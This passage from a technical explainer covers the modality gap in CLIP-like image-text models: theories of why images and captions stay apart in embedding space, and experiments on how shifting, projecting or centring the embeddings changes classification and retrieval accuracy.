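| Loss of a swapped pair | 3.44 | 1.87 | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| Total for four correct and two swapped pairs | 7.01 | 4.41 | 4.126 | 4.142 |

At the low temperature, nearly all of the loss comes from the two swapped pairs, and a gap reduces the loss from their errors. At the high temperature, an error adds hardly more loss than a correct answer, so the four correct pairs outweigh the two swapped ones and closing the gap lowers the total loss slightly.

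### Why a gap closes slowly

Yaras and colleagues turned this trade-off into a theorem about training. In their model, every image has the coordinate $\gamma$ along one axis and every text has $-\gamma$, while the content lies at right angles to that axis. If the unit vectors $h_i$ and $k_j$ hold the content of image $i$ and caption $j$, their similarity is

$$x_i\cdot y_j = (1-\gamma^2)\,h_i\cdot k_j - \gamma^2$$

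The final term is the same for every pair, so it drops out of the loss. The loss then depends only on the similarity in content, multiplied by $(1-\gamma^2)/\tau$. Once the pairs match correctly, increasing this factor lowers the loss, and training can increase it by shrinking the gap or lowering the temperature.

CLIP learns the logarithm of $1/\tau$. Yaras and colleagues show that the temperature and the gap then change together along a fixed curve:

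$$\tau = \tau_0\,\sqrt{\gamma/\gamma_0}\;e^{(\gamma_0^2-\gamma^2)/4}$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\gamma_0$ are the starting values. As the gap shrinks, the temperature falls, the correct captions get probabilities close to 1, and the gradient that would shrink the gap further fades exponentially. The centre distance after training time $t$ is therefore at least a constant times $1/\log(t)^2$. Squaring the training time only quarters this bound.

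The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Images and texts have equal and opposite offsets along a single axis.
- Training follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps.
- Every pair is correctly matched from the start, by a margin that never falls below some positive value.
- The initial temperature is low enough for that margin and the number of pairs.

The third assumption is false early in training, when most pairs are mismatched. Yaras and colleagues prove separately that random embeddings make the gap grow at first. The gap grew in all 100 random initialisations of CLIP, by about 0.15 on average over the first ten steps. They also trained CLIP on 2,048 COCO pairs for 10,000 steps. From step 100 onwards, the gap fell almost linearly in $-1/\log(t)^2$, even while many pairs were mismatched.

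The theorem describes the slowdown better than the final size of the gap. CLIP's temperature fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training. On the curve above, with a starting distance of 1.19, this would leave an offset of about 0.02 along the gap axis, but the measured offset is 0.82. A simplified version of the theory also predicts that the gap should close much faster if the model learns $1/\tau$ directly instead of its logarithm. Yaras and colleagues tried a formula that behaves almost like this, but the gap fell only from 0.294 to 0.284.

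Results with a fixed temperature fit the theory better. In the simplified version, the gap shrinks exponentially when the temperature is fixed, at a rate proportional to $(1/\tau)\,e^{-1/\tau}$. This expression equals 0.37 at a temperature of 1 but less than $10^{-41}$ at 0.01, where the gap would in effect never close. In the COCO experiments, fixed temperatures of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1 produced gaps of 0.12, 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.29 for a learned temperature.

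### Captions that leave out detail

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call information imbalance, meaning that a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. The image alone does not determine which details the caption will include, so the image encoder cannot exactly match the text encoder's embedding of the caption. Schrodi and colleagues argue that once this imbalance limits how close matched pairs can get, the loss can fall further only if images move away from the wrong captions, which drives the two modalities apart.

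One experiment tested how caption detail affects the gap, using images of handwritten digits that varied in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images stayed the same, while the captions gave the digit and between one and five of these attributes, as in "5-large-yellow". The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the trained model's gap. When they named all five, training closed a gap that had been large at the start.

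Fuller captions also led to a smaller gap with real photographs. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a dataset of web images with their texts: one with whole captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter.

Shorter captions also create more mismatched pairs, so the digit experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. With one attribute, only 160 different captions are possible. If all attributes and values are equally common, a batch of 128 contains, for each image, an average of about one other caption with the same content as the image's own, and the loss treats that caption as wrong. With all five attributes, the average is 0.08.

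Contradictory training pairs can make a gap part of the best possible solution, so that further training would not close it. Schrodi and colleagues placed two images and two captions on a circle and searched for the arrangement with the lowest loss. With correct training pairs, each image coincided with its caption, and the two pairs sat on opposite sides of the circle. When a third of the training pairs joined an image to the wrong caption, the best arrangement left 84° between each image and its own caption, and the image and caption centres were 1.19 apart.

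Another of their experiments connects information imbalance to temperature. They trained a model on whole captions, then on quarter captions, with the temperature either free to change or frozen. Shorter captions make the correct match less certain, and the model's probabilities became less certain by a similar amount in both versions. But the gap widened much more with the temperature frozen. This fits the factor $(1-\gamma^2)/\tau$ in the model of Yaras and colleagues, where a wider gap has the same effect as a higher temperature.

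### The dispute over initialisation

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to initialisation and training together. Fahim and colleagues, like Mager and colleagues, attribute it to the contrastive loss instead. They cite their experiment with identical images, in which a gap opened between clusters that initially overlapped. Schrodi and colleagues agree that initialisation cannot be the main factor, but they argue that the main factor is information imbalance.

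To compare the last two explanations, Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical images and gave both encoders the same starting weights. After 1,200 passes through the data, the distance between centres was 0.058. When they randomly cropped the second copy of an image half of the time, removing some of its information, the distance was 0.265. In this setting, the missing information added 0.207, more than three times the distance that the loss produced without it. The 0.058 result also suggests that the 0.06 reported by Fahim and colleagues is a distance rather than a squared distance.

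Another of their tests is less convincing evidence that CLIP's loss can narrow the gap. They drew 1,000 random image embeddings and 1,000 random text embeddings in eight dimensions and adjusted them directly with the loss, without any encoders. The relative modality gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006. The initial 0.499 came from random pairing, since the centres of two such random sets are only about 0.04 apart. The test therefore shows that the loss can match up pairs, but not that it can remove an offset between the centres. The digit models with complete captions are better evidence because they started with a large gap.

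A gap can therefore form without an initial separation, but the starting positions can still affect its final size. The two COCO models of Liang and colleagues differed only in their starting positions, and their final gaps differed by 0.55. Both were trained at a temperature of 0.01, at which the theory of Yaras and colleagues predicts that the gap will barely close. Most plausibly, the captions and the temperature determine the size towards which the gap tends, and the starting distance matters when training is too slow or too short to reach that size.

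### Causes that also change accuracy

Some of these causes affect accuracy whether or not the gap plays any part in it:

- **Mismatched pairs** lower retrieval scores by definition, because another caption ranks above the right one.
- **Fuller captions** improve the model as well as shrinking the gap. On CC12M, whole captions gave clearly better retrieval than half captions, and in the digit experiment accuracy rose with the number of attributes.
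- **A very high temperature** closes the gap but harms the model. Mistretta and colleagues tested their two fine-tuned models on finding similar images in five datasets. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 27.0 for the model trained at a temperature of 1 and 39.3 for the one trained at 0.01. Smaller increases can help, since Yaras and colleagues found better image-text retrieval at a fixed temperature of 0.04 than with a learned one.
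- **Initialisation** has an unknown effect, because Liang and colleagues reported the gaps of their two COCO models but not their accuracy.

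## What geometry implies for accuracy

A gap between images and texts lowers accuracy only if it changes which caption or class ranks first. In the model that Yaras and colleagues use, images and texts lie in two parallel planes, at $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ along the axis of the gap. An image with content $u$ and a text with content $v$ then have the similarity

$$x\cdot y = (1-\gamma^2)\,u\cdot v - \gamma^2$$

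The term $-\gamma^2$ cancels in any comparison between two texts, as it does in the loss, and the positive factor $1-\gamma^2$ scales all differences equally. The text whose content is most similar to the image therefore scores highest, however large the gap is, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1.

If this offset accounted for all of CLIP's centre distance of 0.82, $\gamma$ would be 0.41. Two texts with content similarities of 0.50 and 0.45 would then score 0.25 and 0.21, so the first would still rank higher. At a temperature of 0.01, its probability would fall only slightly, from 99.3% without a gap to 98.5%.

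Sharma and Saxena split each image-text score into the similarity between the components orthogonal to the gap and the product $\beta_x\beta_t$ of the image's and text's coordinates along it. In classification, $\beta_x$ is fixed for a given image, so if all class prototypes have the same $\beta_t$, the product adds the same amount to every class's score and does not affect the ranking of classes. This holds even if $\beta_x$ varies between images. When a caption is used to retrieve images, the images need to have the same $\beta_x$ instead.

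SigLIP's loss also permits a harmless gap. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) proves that this loss can approach zero exactly when a single threshold separates the similarities of all matched pairs from those of all mismatched pairs. Every such arrangement gives perfect retrieval, although images and captions typically don't coincide. The globe with images at 30° north and captions at 30° south is an example, since matched pairs have a similarity of 0.50 and mismatched pairs −0.63.

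The constant offset from the modality gap no longer cancels when a ranked list contains both images and texts. In the parallel-planes model, two images have a similarity of $(1-\gamma^2)\,u\cdot u' + \gamma^2$, so for an image query, an image candidate scores $2\gamma^2$ higher than a text with equally similar content. With $\gamma = 0.41$, this advantage is 0.34, far larger than most score differences due to content.

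### When a shift changes the ranking

Real class prototypes don't all have the same coordinate along the gap, so moving the embeddings can change the answer. Sato and colleagues analyse a shift that moves each image embedding $x$ by $-\alpha g$ and each class prototype $t_c$ by $+\alpha g$, where $g$ is the gap vector. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two centres meet. Before any rescaling, the new score is

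$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = x\cdot t_c + \alpha\,x\cdot g - \alpha\,g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class, so only $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ changes the relative scores. It adds an offset that depends on the class but not on the image.

Suppose the right class scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.28, and that $g\cdot t$ is −0.30 for the right class and −0.40 for the wrong one. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the shift adds 0.15 to the right class's score and 0.20 to the wrong one's, so the wrong class now scores higher, at 0.48 against 0.45, before the terms common to both. The wrong class's prototype lies further from the images along the gap, which lowered its original similarity to the image, and the shift removes that penalty.

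More generally, let a correction raise the score of the right class $r$ by $\delta_r$ and that of a wrong class $c$ by $\delta_c$. A correct answer flips to $c$ when

$$\delta_c - \delta_r > s_r - s_c$$

where $s_r - s_c$ is the original margin. For the shift, the left side is $\alpha\,(g\cdot t_r - g\cdot t_c)$. In the example it equals $0.10\,\alpha$ and the margin is 0.02, so the answer flips once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, when the shift has closed 40% of the gap. If no two prototypes differ in $g\cdot t$ by more than $D$, the shift cannot change any answer with a margin above $\alpha D$.

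The effect also depends on which modality is moved and whether the embeddings are then rescaled to length 1. The table continues the example with a gap of 0.82 and $g\cdot x = 0.32$, the average implied by the COCO similarities from Liang and colleagues.

| Operation at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Right class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Move the image only | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Move the prototypes only | 0.46 | 0.44 |
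| Move the prototypes only, then rescale | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Move both, then rescale | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Moving only the prototypes adds the same amount to both scores. But the move shortens the wrong prototype to 0.88 and the right one to 0.93, so rescaling raises the wrong prototype's score more and reverses the ranking. Sato and colleagues rescale in their experiments, so they treat $-g\cdot t_c$ as an approximation to the real bias.

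The same bonus can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The derivation gives no reason to expect a shift to raise or lower accuracy overall. The effect depends on whether a prototype's position along the gap helps to identify the class, which can only be determined by measurement.

### Parallel or tilted planes

Chowers and colleagues give a reason to expect nearly parallel planes. They treat embeddings as points that gradient descent can move freely, starting in two tight clusters that lie far apart. The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from a weighted average of all the images. The push is stronger when the images together assign the caption a total probability above 1. At the start, the captions nearest to the images meet this condition, so they move away from the images while the furthest captions move towards them. The same happens to the images,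 and each cluster becomes thinner along the gap.

Their second theorem starts from a state in which neither the image embeddings nor the caption embeddings vary along a certain direction. If the probabilities each caption receives from the images sum to exactly 1, and those each image receives from the captions do too, the pull and the push cancel in that direction. Training then leaves the separation in that direction unchanged and aligns the pairs in all others. After training, the same vector separates every image from its caption, and it is perpendicular to the variation within both modalities.

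The condition on the total probabilities is essential. In one simulation, Chowers and colleagues started with two clusters that had no thickness along the gap, but the central points had totals above 1, and training closed the gap completely. The gap also closed in simulations at temperatures of 1 and above. In runs that kept a gap, the totals approached 1 late in training.

CLIP has not reached the end state of the theorem, in which the offset between the centres would account for the whole distance between matched pairs. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the offset accounts for about a third of the mean squared distance. Accuracy requires only the weaker condition that the candidates have the same coordinate along the gap. Chowers and colleagues subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings and found that the angle between the gap vector and the resulting embeddings was close to 90°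 in several models.

But an angle close to 90° may not be enough to preserve the ranking. In the example above, the two values of $g\cdot t$ differ from their average by only 0.05. If the prototypes lie 0.70 from the text centre, as COCO captions do on average, this difference corresponds to an angle five degrees from 90°. The shift still reverses the ranking because the margin is also small.

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, assume a different geometry, in which the images lie in one plane through the centre of the sphere and the texts in another, tilted by an angle $\phi$. In this geometry, the gap does reduce accuracy. They prove that the loss is lowest when the tilt is as small as the encoders allow and each image and its caption have the same component along the directions the planes share. Even then, an image's own caption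 is not the most similar point in the text plane.

For example, if the planes meet at 60°, an image 40° from the image centre and its caption 40° from the text centre have a similarity of $\sin^2 40° + \cos^2 40°\cos 60° = 0.71$. Another caption in the same direction but 59° from the text centre has a similarity of 0.75, so it ranks higher. This causes an error only if the candidate list contains such a caption.

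Yi and colleagues derive a method for closing the gap that keeps only the shared directions and rescales. Under their assumptions, this gives every image the same embedding as its caption. For a base-size CLIP on ImageNet, it reduced the angle between the centres from 71° to 50°, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.5%. Shifting the embeddings along the gap vector instead reduced the angle to 52° and accuracy to 60.4%.

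The projection therefore does less damage than the shift, but it doesn't produce the improvement the theory predicts. Yi and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that any two images are exactly as similar as their captions, which does not hold in CLIP.

### Robustness to perturbed embeddings

A gap that leaves accuracy unchanged can still make a model's answers less stable. Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that a query keeps the same nearest neighbour after noise changes the candidates' embeddings. A wrong answer that stays the same also counts as robust.

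Their proof is simplest for two classes. Let $w$ be the difference between the two prototypes, and $z$ the vector from their midpoint to the image. The image belongs to the first class if $w\cdot z > 0$. Noise in the prototypes turns $w$ into $w + \eta$, so this answer changes if $\eta\cdot z < -w\cdot z$. When the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate of each prototype, $\eta\cdot z$ has variance $2\sigma^2\|z\|^2$.

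If the gap is perpendicular to $w$, closing it leaves $w\cdot z$ unchanged but shortens $z$, so the noise has less effect. With a margin of 0.02 and normally distributed noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, the answer for an image 1.10 from the midpoint has about a 10% chance of changing. Closing a gap of 0.82 reduces the distance to 0.73 and the chance to about 3%. The proof also assumes that the noise averages to zero over the candidates, so that it tilts the boundary between the classes without shifting it sideways.

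Because real gap vectors are not exactly perpendicular to the candidates, Chowers and colleagues correct the vector before using it. They compute the principal components $V$ of the candidates' embeddings and remove the part of the gap vector that lies along them:

$$g' = g - VV^{\top}g$$

Moving the candidates along $g'$ towards the query's modality cannot change any nearest neighbour and requires no retraining. However, $g'$ may be much shorter than $g$. The 1,000 class prototypes of ImageNet can span all 512 dimensions of a base-size CLIP, in which case $g'$ is zero. An approximate version therefore removes only the components of $g$ with large variance. In one test on ImageNet and COCO, it raised robustness by about 10% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

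Chowers and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of disturbance:

- **Random noise.** They added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings and averaged over 100 draws. Robustness rose as the gap closed and fell as it widened, both in zero-shot classification and in multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy without noise stayed the same, as it must when the shift is exactly perpendicular to the texts.
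- **Quantisation.** They rounded every coordinate of the embeddings to one of a limited number of levels between −3 and 3, as a system might do to save storage. Several versions of CLIP kept more of their answers when the gap was smaller. Rounding errors don't always average to zero, and the best results came from minimising the gap between the rounded embeddings.
- **Changed answers.** For each multiple-choice question, they replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and drew new wrong answers at random. Over 500 such samples, accuracy on the altered questions rose as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original questions did not change.

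The theorem does not explain the third result. Its proof assumes unrelated errors with a mean of zero, but Chowers and colleagues found that rewording moves many text embeddings in a common direction, mostly within the space that the texts already occupy. A shift perpendicular to the altered answers would also leave accuracy on them unchanged, so the improvement must come from answers that were not perpendicular to the shift. The wrong answers were also new, so the test covers more than rewording.

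### The information that exact alignment removes

The arguments so far concern where embeddings lie, but forcing images and captions together can also change what the embeddings contain. In *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), this becomes a lower bound on prediction error. Let $X_V$ be an image, $X_T$ its text and $Y$ the label to predict. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The information gap is

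$$\Delta_p = |I(X_T;Y) - I(X_V;Y)|$$

If the encoders give every image exactly the same embedding as its text, the best predictor that uses the embeddings has a cross-entropy loss at least $\Delta_p$ higher than the best predictor that uses the original image and text.

The proof takes three steps. First, when the two embeddings are identical, the second adds no information to the first. Second, an encoder cannot add information about the label, so the shared embedding contains no more of it than the less informative input does. Third, the original inputs together contain at least as much as the more informative one, which exceeds the less informative one by $\Delta_p$, so the shared embedding contains at least $\Delta_p$ less than the inputs together.

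Suppose half the photographs in a set show red cars and half show blue ones, but every caption is "a car". The images then contain one bit of information about colour that the captions lack. If each image must have the same embedding as its caption, all the images share one embedding, and no classifier can recover the colour from it. The loss in predicting colour is therefore at least one bit, the same as from guessing.

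The theorem has little to do with the centre distance, because it requires every image embedding to coincide with the embedding of its own caption, which a centre distance of 0 does not guarantee. Jiang and colleagues note that approximate alignment weakens the bound by an amount that depends on how far the pairs are from exact alignment.

They also point out that the same bound holds whenever each text embedding determines the image embedding and vice versa. A constant offset meets this condition, so two modalities separated by the same vector for every pair lose as much information as two that coincide. The globe has a centre distance of 1.0 and is subject to the full bound. Shifting a trained model's images by a fixed vector removes no information, because the shift is reversible.

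The comparison with the original inputs doesn't match zero-shot classification either, where the model receives an image and class names but no caption. Exact alignment still prevents an image embedding from containing more information about the label than the caption does, so a linear probe trained on the car images could not learn their colour.

The bound can also understate the loss. Suppose the label consists of two independent bits, one visible only in the image and the other stated only in the text. Both inputs are equally informative, so $\Delta_p$ is 0. But if the image and text embeddings were identical, they could not contain either bit, so the actual loss would be two bits.

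Jiang and colleagues also trained models on COCO with an extra loss term that pulled matched pairs together, and varied the term's weight. Retrieval performance on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, barely changed when the distance between pairs changed. This result is compatible with the theorem but hardly tests it, because matching images to captions depends on information that both contain. A better test would use labels for information that the captions leave out.

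### Separate positions for uncertain images and captions

Another argument for keeping images and captions apart concerns uncertainty. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) defines an item's conformity as its average cosine similarity to the other items in a set. Conformity is high for a common street scene and low for an unusual object. On COCO, it is almost perfectly correlated with an item's similarity to the mean of its modality, so common items lie closer to the mean than unusual ones.

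Levi and Gilboa argue that being near the mean helps with embeddings of common scenes, whose images may fit several captions in a batch although the loss counts only one as correct. An embedding near the mean is moderately similar to many others, which limits the penalty for ranking another suitable caption higher. This works only if the mean is far from the centre of the sphere. In a simulation with 1,000 random vectors around the origin, the mean direction was no more similar to the vectors than an outlying vector was. When they moved all the vectors away from the origin, the mean direction became much more similar to them.

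An image and its caption can differ in conformity, for instance when someone describes an ordinary scene in unusual words. The image should then lie near the mean and the caption far from it, which is impossible if both occupy the same point. According to Levi and Gilboa, separate positions allow the embeddings to represent uncertainty separately for each modality.

To test this, they moved the image embeddings towards and away from the origin and compared the distributions of conformity for images and captions. The distributions matched best near the image embeddings' actual position in CLIP, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of about 0.14. The loss was also lowest near that position.

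This is weak evidence about the centre distance, because the images were not moved towards the texts. Given the similarities Liang and colleagues report, moving the image centre to the origin would reduce the centre distance only from 0.82 to about 0.71. The comparison also uses the two overall distributions, so it doesn't show whether individual pairs benefit from separate positions.

The argument supports a distance between an image and its caption, but not between the centres of the two modalities. Even if both modalities had the same centre, an ordinary image could lie near it and its unusual caption far away. The need to express different uncertainties is therefore a reason for the variance $V$ in the pair-distance identity to be above zero, but the centre distance could still be zero.

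## Experiments that shift the embeddings of a trained model

Shifting the embeddings of a single model rules out differences in size and training data, which can confound comparisons between models.

Moving the embeddings changes more than the distance between the centres. A shift along the gap vector adds a different amount to each class's score, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 changes the scores again. Two operations that bring the centres equally close can therefore change different predictions. The encoders also weren't trained with the embeddings in these new positions, so a poor result doesn't show that a model trained without a gap would do badly.

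### A tuned shift gives small gains

Liang and colleagues ran the first such experiment, with a base-size CLIP (B/16). They narrowed or widened the gap by shifting the embeddings, as in their test of the loss, and measured zero-shot performance at each distance. The table gives the best result on each dataset. Scores are accuracies, except for HatefulMemes, where they are the percentage chance that a hateful meme ranks above a harmless one.

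| Dataset | Original gap | Best gap | Gain in points | Best gap compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 90.13 | 90.81 | 0.68 | larger |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 66.58 | 67.37 | 0.79 | smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.10 | 56.45 | 2.35 | smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89 | 53.96 | 0.07 | larger |
| HatefulMemes | 58.00 | 58.11 | 0.11 | larger |

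The best gap was larger than the original on three datasets and smaller on two, so neither direction was better in general.

The gains probably overstate the improvement a user could achieve. Liang and colleagues do not describe using separate images to choose the shift, and they appear to have picked the best distance using the same labels they used to compute the scores. Because the options include leaving the embeddings unshifted, the best score cannot be lower than the original, even if all the variation is noise. The gains of 0.07 and 0.11 points are therefore not evidence that a larger gap helps on those two datasets.

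For the other three datasets, they repeated the comparison on all the images, including the training images, and obtained p-values below 0.01. That test treats the shift as if they had fixed it in advance. The EuroSAT gain is the most credible of the three, because Sato and colleagues later found that closing the gap raised accuracy on EuroSAT with the same CLIP architecture.

Liang and colleagues also tested fairness on photographs of faces, with crime-related words and animals among the possible labels. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for all seven racial groups. For white people, the most affected group, the share fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. Almost closing the gap raised the share for every group.

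### Deleting the dimensions that separate the modalities

A few dimensions account for most of CLIP's gap, so deleting them might close it. Schrodi and colleagues set dimensions to zero one after another, starting with the one where the image and text means differ most, and rescaled the resulting vectors. The gap closed gradually, while performance fell sharply and then partly recovered.

They explain the drop with a small example. An image has the vector (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its correct caption (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The image's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the correct caption and 0.975 with the wrong one. Without the first dimension, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption scores higher. If the second dimension is also removed, the correct caption scores higher again.

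Deleting the first dimension affects the ranking even though both captions have the same value there. Nearly all of the right caption's length lies in that dimension, so less than 3% of the original vector remains. Rescaling stretches this remainder to full length, so small components that hardly mattered before now determine the ranking.

Schrodi and colleagues also give a reason not to expect shifting a whole modality to improve performance. They averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings of each class separately, then compared how the two modalities order a class's neighbours. Converted to Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their results for CLIP are 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and about 0 on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. If "cat" has different neighbours among the images than among the texts, no single shift can make the two arrangements match.

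Zero-shot classification, however, only requires the nearest prototype to be the right one, and CLIP often meets this requirement despite the differences in neighbour order. These differences therefore explain the lack of improvement better than they explain the losses.

In another of their experiments, a shift hardly affected accuracy. They represented each object or attribute by the average of the embeddings of all the texts that mention it, minus the average text embedding. Adding the average image embedding to these vectors raised their cosine similarity to the corresponding image vectors from about 0.4 to almost 0.9, but changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points across two models, two datasets and both kinds of concept. Adding the same vector to every candidate adds the same amount to every score for a given image, so only rescaling the shifted vectors could change an answer.

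### Predictions pile up on a few classes

In the most detailed study of the ordinary shift, Sato and colleagues tested a base-size CLIP (B/32) on ten classification datasets, including ImageNet and collections of flower, food, pet and aircraft photographs. They varied the strength $\alpha$ from −0.5, which doubles the distance between the centres before rescaling, to 0.5, which closes it. The gap shrank steadily as $\alpha$ increased. Average accuracy rose slightly, peaked at around $\alpha = 0.1$ and then fell. At $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy was 15.1 points lower than with the unshifted model.

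Across the datasets, each at its worst setting, the shift made 33,804 correct predictions wrong and 5,238 wrong predictions correct. On average, 67.2% of a dataset's newly wrong predictions were assigned to just five classes. That share is extreme for datasets with a hundred or more classes. It is less surprising for CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten classes each, because five classes would receive about half of the errors even if they were spread evenly.

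Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness and measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class receives the same number of predictions and approaches 1 when a single class receives nearly all of them. In each of the ten datasets, accuracy was lower at the strengths where predictions were more concentrated, with an average rank correlation of −0.92. At a given strength, datasets with a larger rise in concentration also tended to lose more accuracy, so the shared dependence on $\alpha$ does not fully explain the relationship.

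The class bonus from the shift predicts which classes attract the extra predictions. For a class with prototype $t_c$, the bonus is proportional to

$$-g\cdot t_c = \bar{y}\cdot t_c - \bar{x}\cdot t_c$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average image and the average prototype. The shift therefore favours a class whose prototype resembles the other prototypes but not the images. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the mean rank correlation between this bonus and the number of predictions a class received was 0.74. A class may have received many predictions even before the shift, so the increase in predictions is a better test. There the correlation was 0.80, and for the number of newly wrong answers it was 0.78. Both were positive in all ten datasets.

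Next, after shifting the embeddings at $\alpha = 0.5$, they subtracted $\alpha$ times the bonus from each class's score. This reduced concentration in every dataset and recovered part of the lost accuracy in most of them.

The intervention is not fully independent of the theory. Without rescaling, the bonus is the only part of the shift that differs between classes, so subtracting it would restore every original prediction. The experiment adds a measure of how much rescaling matters. Accuracy recovered only in part, so rescaling must have caused some of the loss.

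When Sato and colleagues applied full centring after the shift, accuracy varied by an average of 0.2 points over the whole range of $\alpha$, compared with 18.5 points without centring.

Several other explanations failed their tests:

- **Short prompts.** On CIFAR-100, they replaced the template with five descriptions of each class written by a language model. The shift still lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 46.3% and raised the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.60.
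- **Rearranged prototypes.** The similarities between prototypes were almost the same before and after the shift, with a correlation of 0.994.
- **Small models.** A large CLIP (L/14) lost 10.5 points on average at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 22.0 points on ImageNet.
- **Plain cosine scoring.** They also tried a score that penalises prototypes with high similarity to their nearest images. It halved the average loss to 7.4 points but did not remove it.

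These results concern one way of closing the gap. Sato and colleagues do not extend them to retrieval, where a smaller gap might still help.

### Four operations with the same name

Sharma and Saxena measured the effects of their four ways of removing the gap, one of which is full centring. The fixed offset subtracts each modality's average coordinate along the gap. Projection removes each embedding's own coordinate along the gap, leaving a shorter vector $z_\perp$, and projection with rescaling stretches $z_\perp$ back to length 1.

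They estimated the direction and the averages on one half of each dataset and measured performance on the other half, using five different splits, so that they didn't choose the correction on the same data they used for scoring. For zero-shot classification they used five datasets and three base-size encoders, two from CLIP and one from SigLIP. The table also gives their results for the two kinds of retrieval, on scales from 0 to 1.

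| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy, in points | Ordinary retrieval, average recall | Mixed image-text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection and rescaling | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Full centring | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The first two operations left almost identical gaps, of 0.05821 and 0.05817, and had almost identical effects. Both subtract similar amounts from each class's score. The fixed offset, which Sharma and Saxena applied only to the images in this test, subtracts the average image coordinate times the prototype's coordinate, while projection uses the image's own coordinate instead of the average.

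The fixed offset changed 27.07% of all predictions, although the net loss in accuracy was small. It turned 7.82% from right to wrong and 5.76% from wrong to right, and moved another 13.49% from one wrong class to another.

Rescaling made the loss more than four times as large. In the earlier example, the right class scored 0.30 and the wrong one 0.28, with the wrong prototype further from the images along the gap. Projection raises these scores to 0.44 and 0.47, putting the wrong class ahead. It also shortens the wrong prototype more, because a larger part of that prototype lay along the gap, so rescaling then stretches it more. This adds to the bonus the wrong class already had, and the scores become 0.52 and 0.59.

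This also helps explain why Sato and colleagues' shift did much more harm than the fixed offset. Before rescaling, the shift at $\alpha = 0.5$ changes a class's score by 0.41 times the prototype's coordinate along the gap, and the fixed offset changes it by 0.39 times that coordinate, using CLIP's COCO figures. But Sato and colleagues rescaled and lost 15.1 points on average, whereas Sharma and Saxena did not rescale after the fixed offset and lost 2.06. The datasets also differ, so rescaling may not account for the whole difference.

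Full centring is the only operation of the four that raised average zero-shot accuracy. Like the shift at $\alpha = 0.5$, it brings the two centres together, but it moves both to the origin instead of to the midpoint between them. Expanding the new score before rescaling shows why this matters:

$$(x-\bar{x})\cdot(t_c-\bar{y}) = x\cdot t_c - \bar{x}\cdot t_c - x\cdot\bar{y} + \bar{x}\cdot\bar{y}$$

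Only the first two terms depend on the class. The second, $\bar{x}\cdot t_c$, is the average score that class $c$ receives over all the images. Full centring subtracts it, so every class has the same average score and none can be predicted often merely because its prototype is fairly similar to every image. The ordinary shift subtracts only half of this average and adds a term that favours classes whose prototypes resemble the others.

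Equal average scores suit a dataset with the same number of images in each class better than one where some classes are more common. In Sato and colleagues' experiments, centring the unshifted model changed accuracy by between −4.2 points on Flowers102, which has the second most uneven class sizes of the ten datasets, and +4.1 points on EuroSAT. With a generic prompt, the gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points. EuroSAT is also one of Sharma and Saxena's five datasets, and a gain of that size there would by itself raise their average by about three points. Their average gain of 2.47 points should therefore not be expected on every task.

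They also tested their account on a new model, an OpenCLIP network with a different image encoder. Before the test, they predicted from the model's geometry whether each operation would help or harm each task. Ten of the 12 predictions were right. They predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately.

### Retrieval from one modality or two

In ordinary retrieval, all four operations lowered recall. Sharma and Saxena tested image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval with five encoders on Flickr30k and three on COCO. Projection and rescaling reduced their score, the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10, from 0.851 to 0.707.

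They then recovered most of the loss by changing only how the score treats a candidate's length. If $N_q$ and $N_c$ are the lengths of the query and the candidate after projection, their corrected score is

$$S_\gamma = \frac{q_\perp\cdot c_\perp}{N_q\,N_c^{\,1-\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the score is the ordinary cosine similarity after projection. With $\gamma = 1$, the candidate's length affects the score only through the dot product. The formula for $\gamma$ uses the average coordinates of images and texts and the similarity of matched pairs. It gives values above 1, which lower the scores of candidates that lost much of their length. This raised recall to 0.844 and recovered 95% of the loss.

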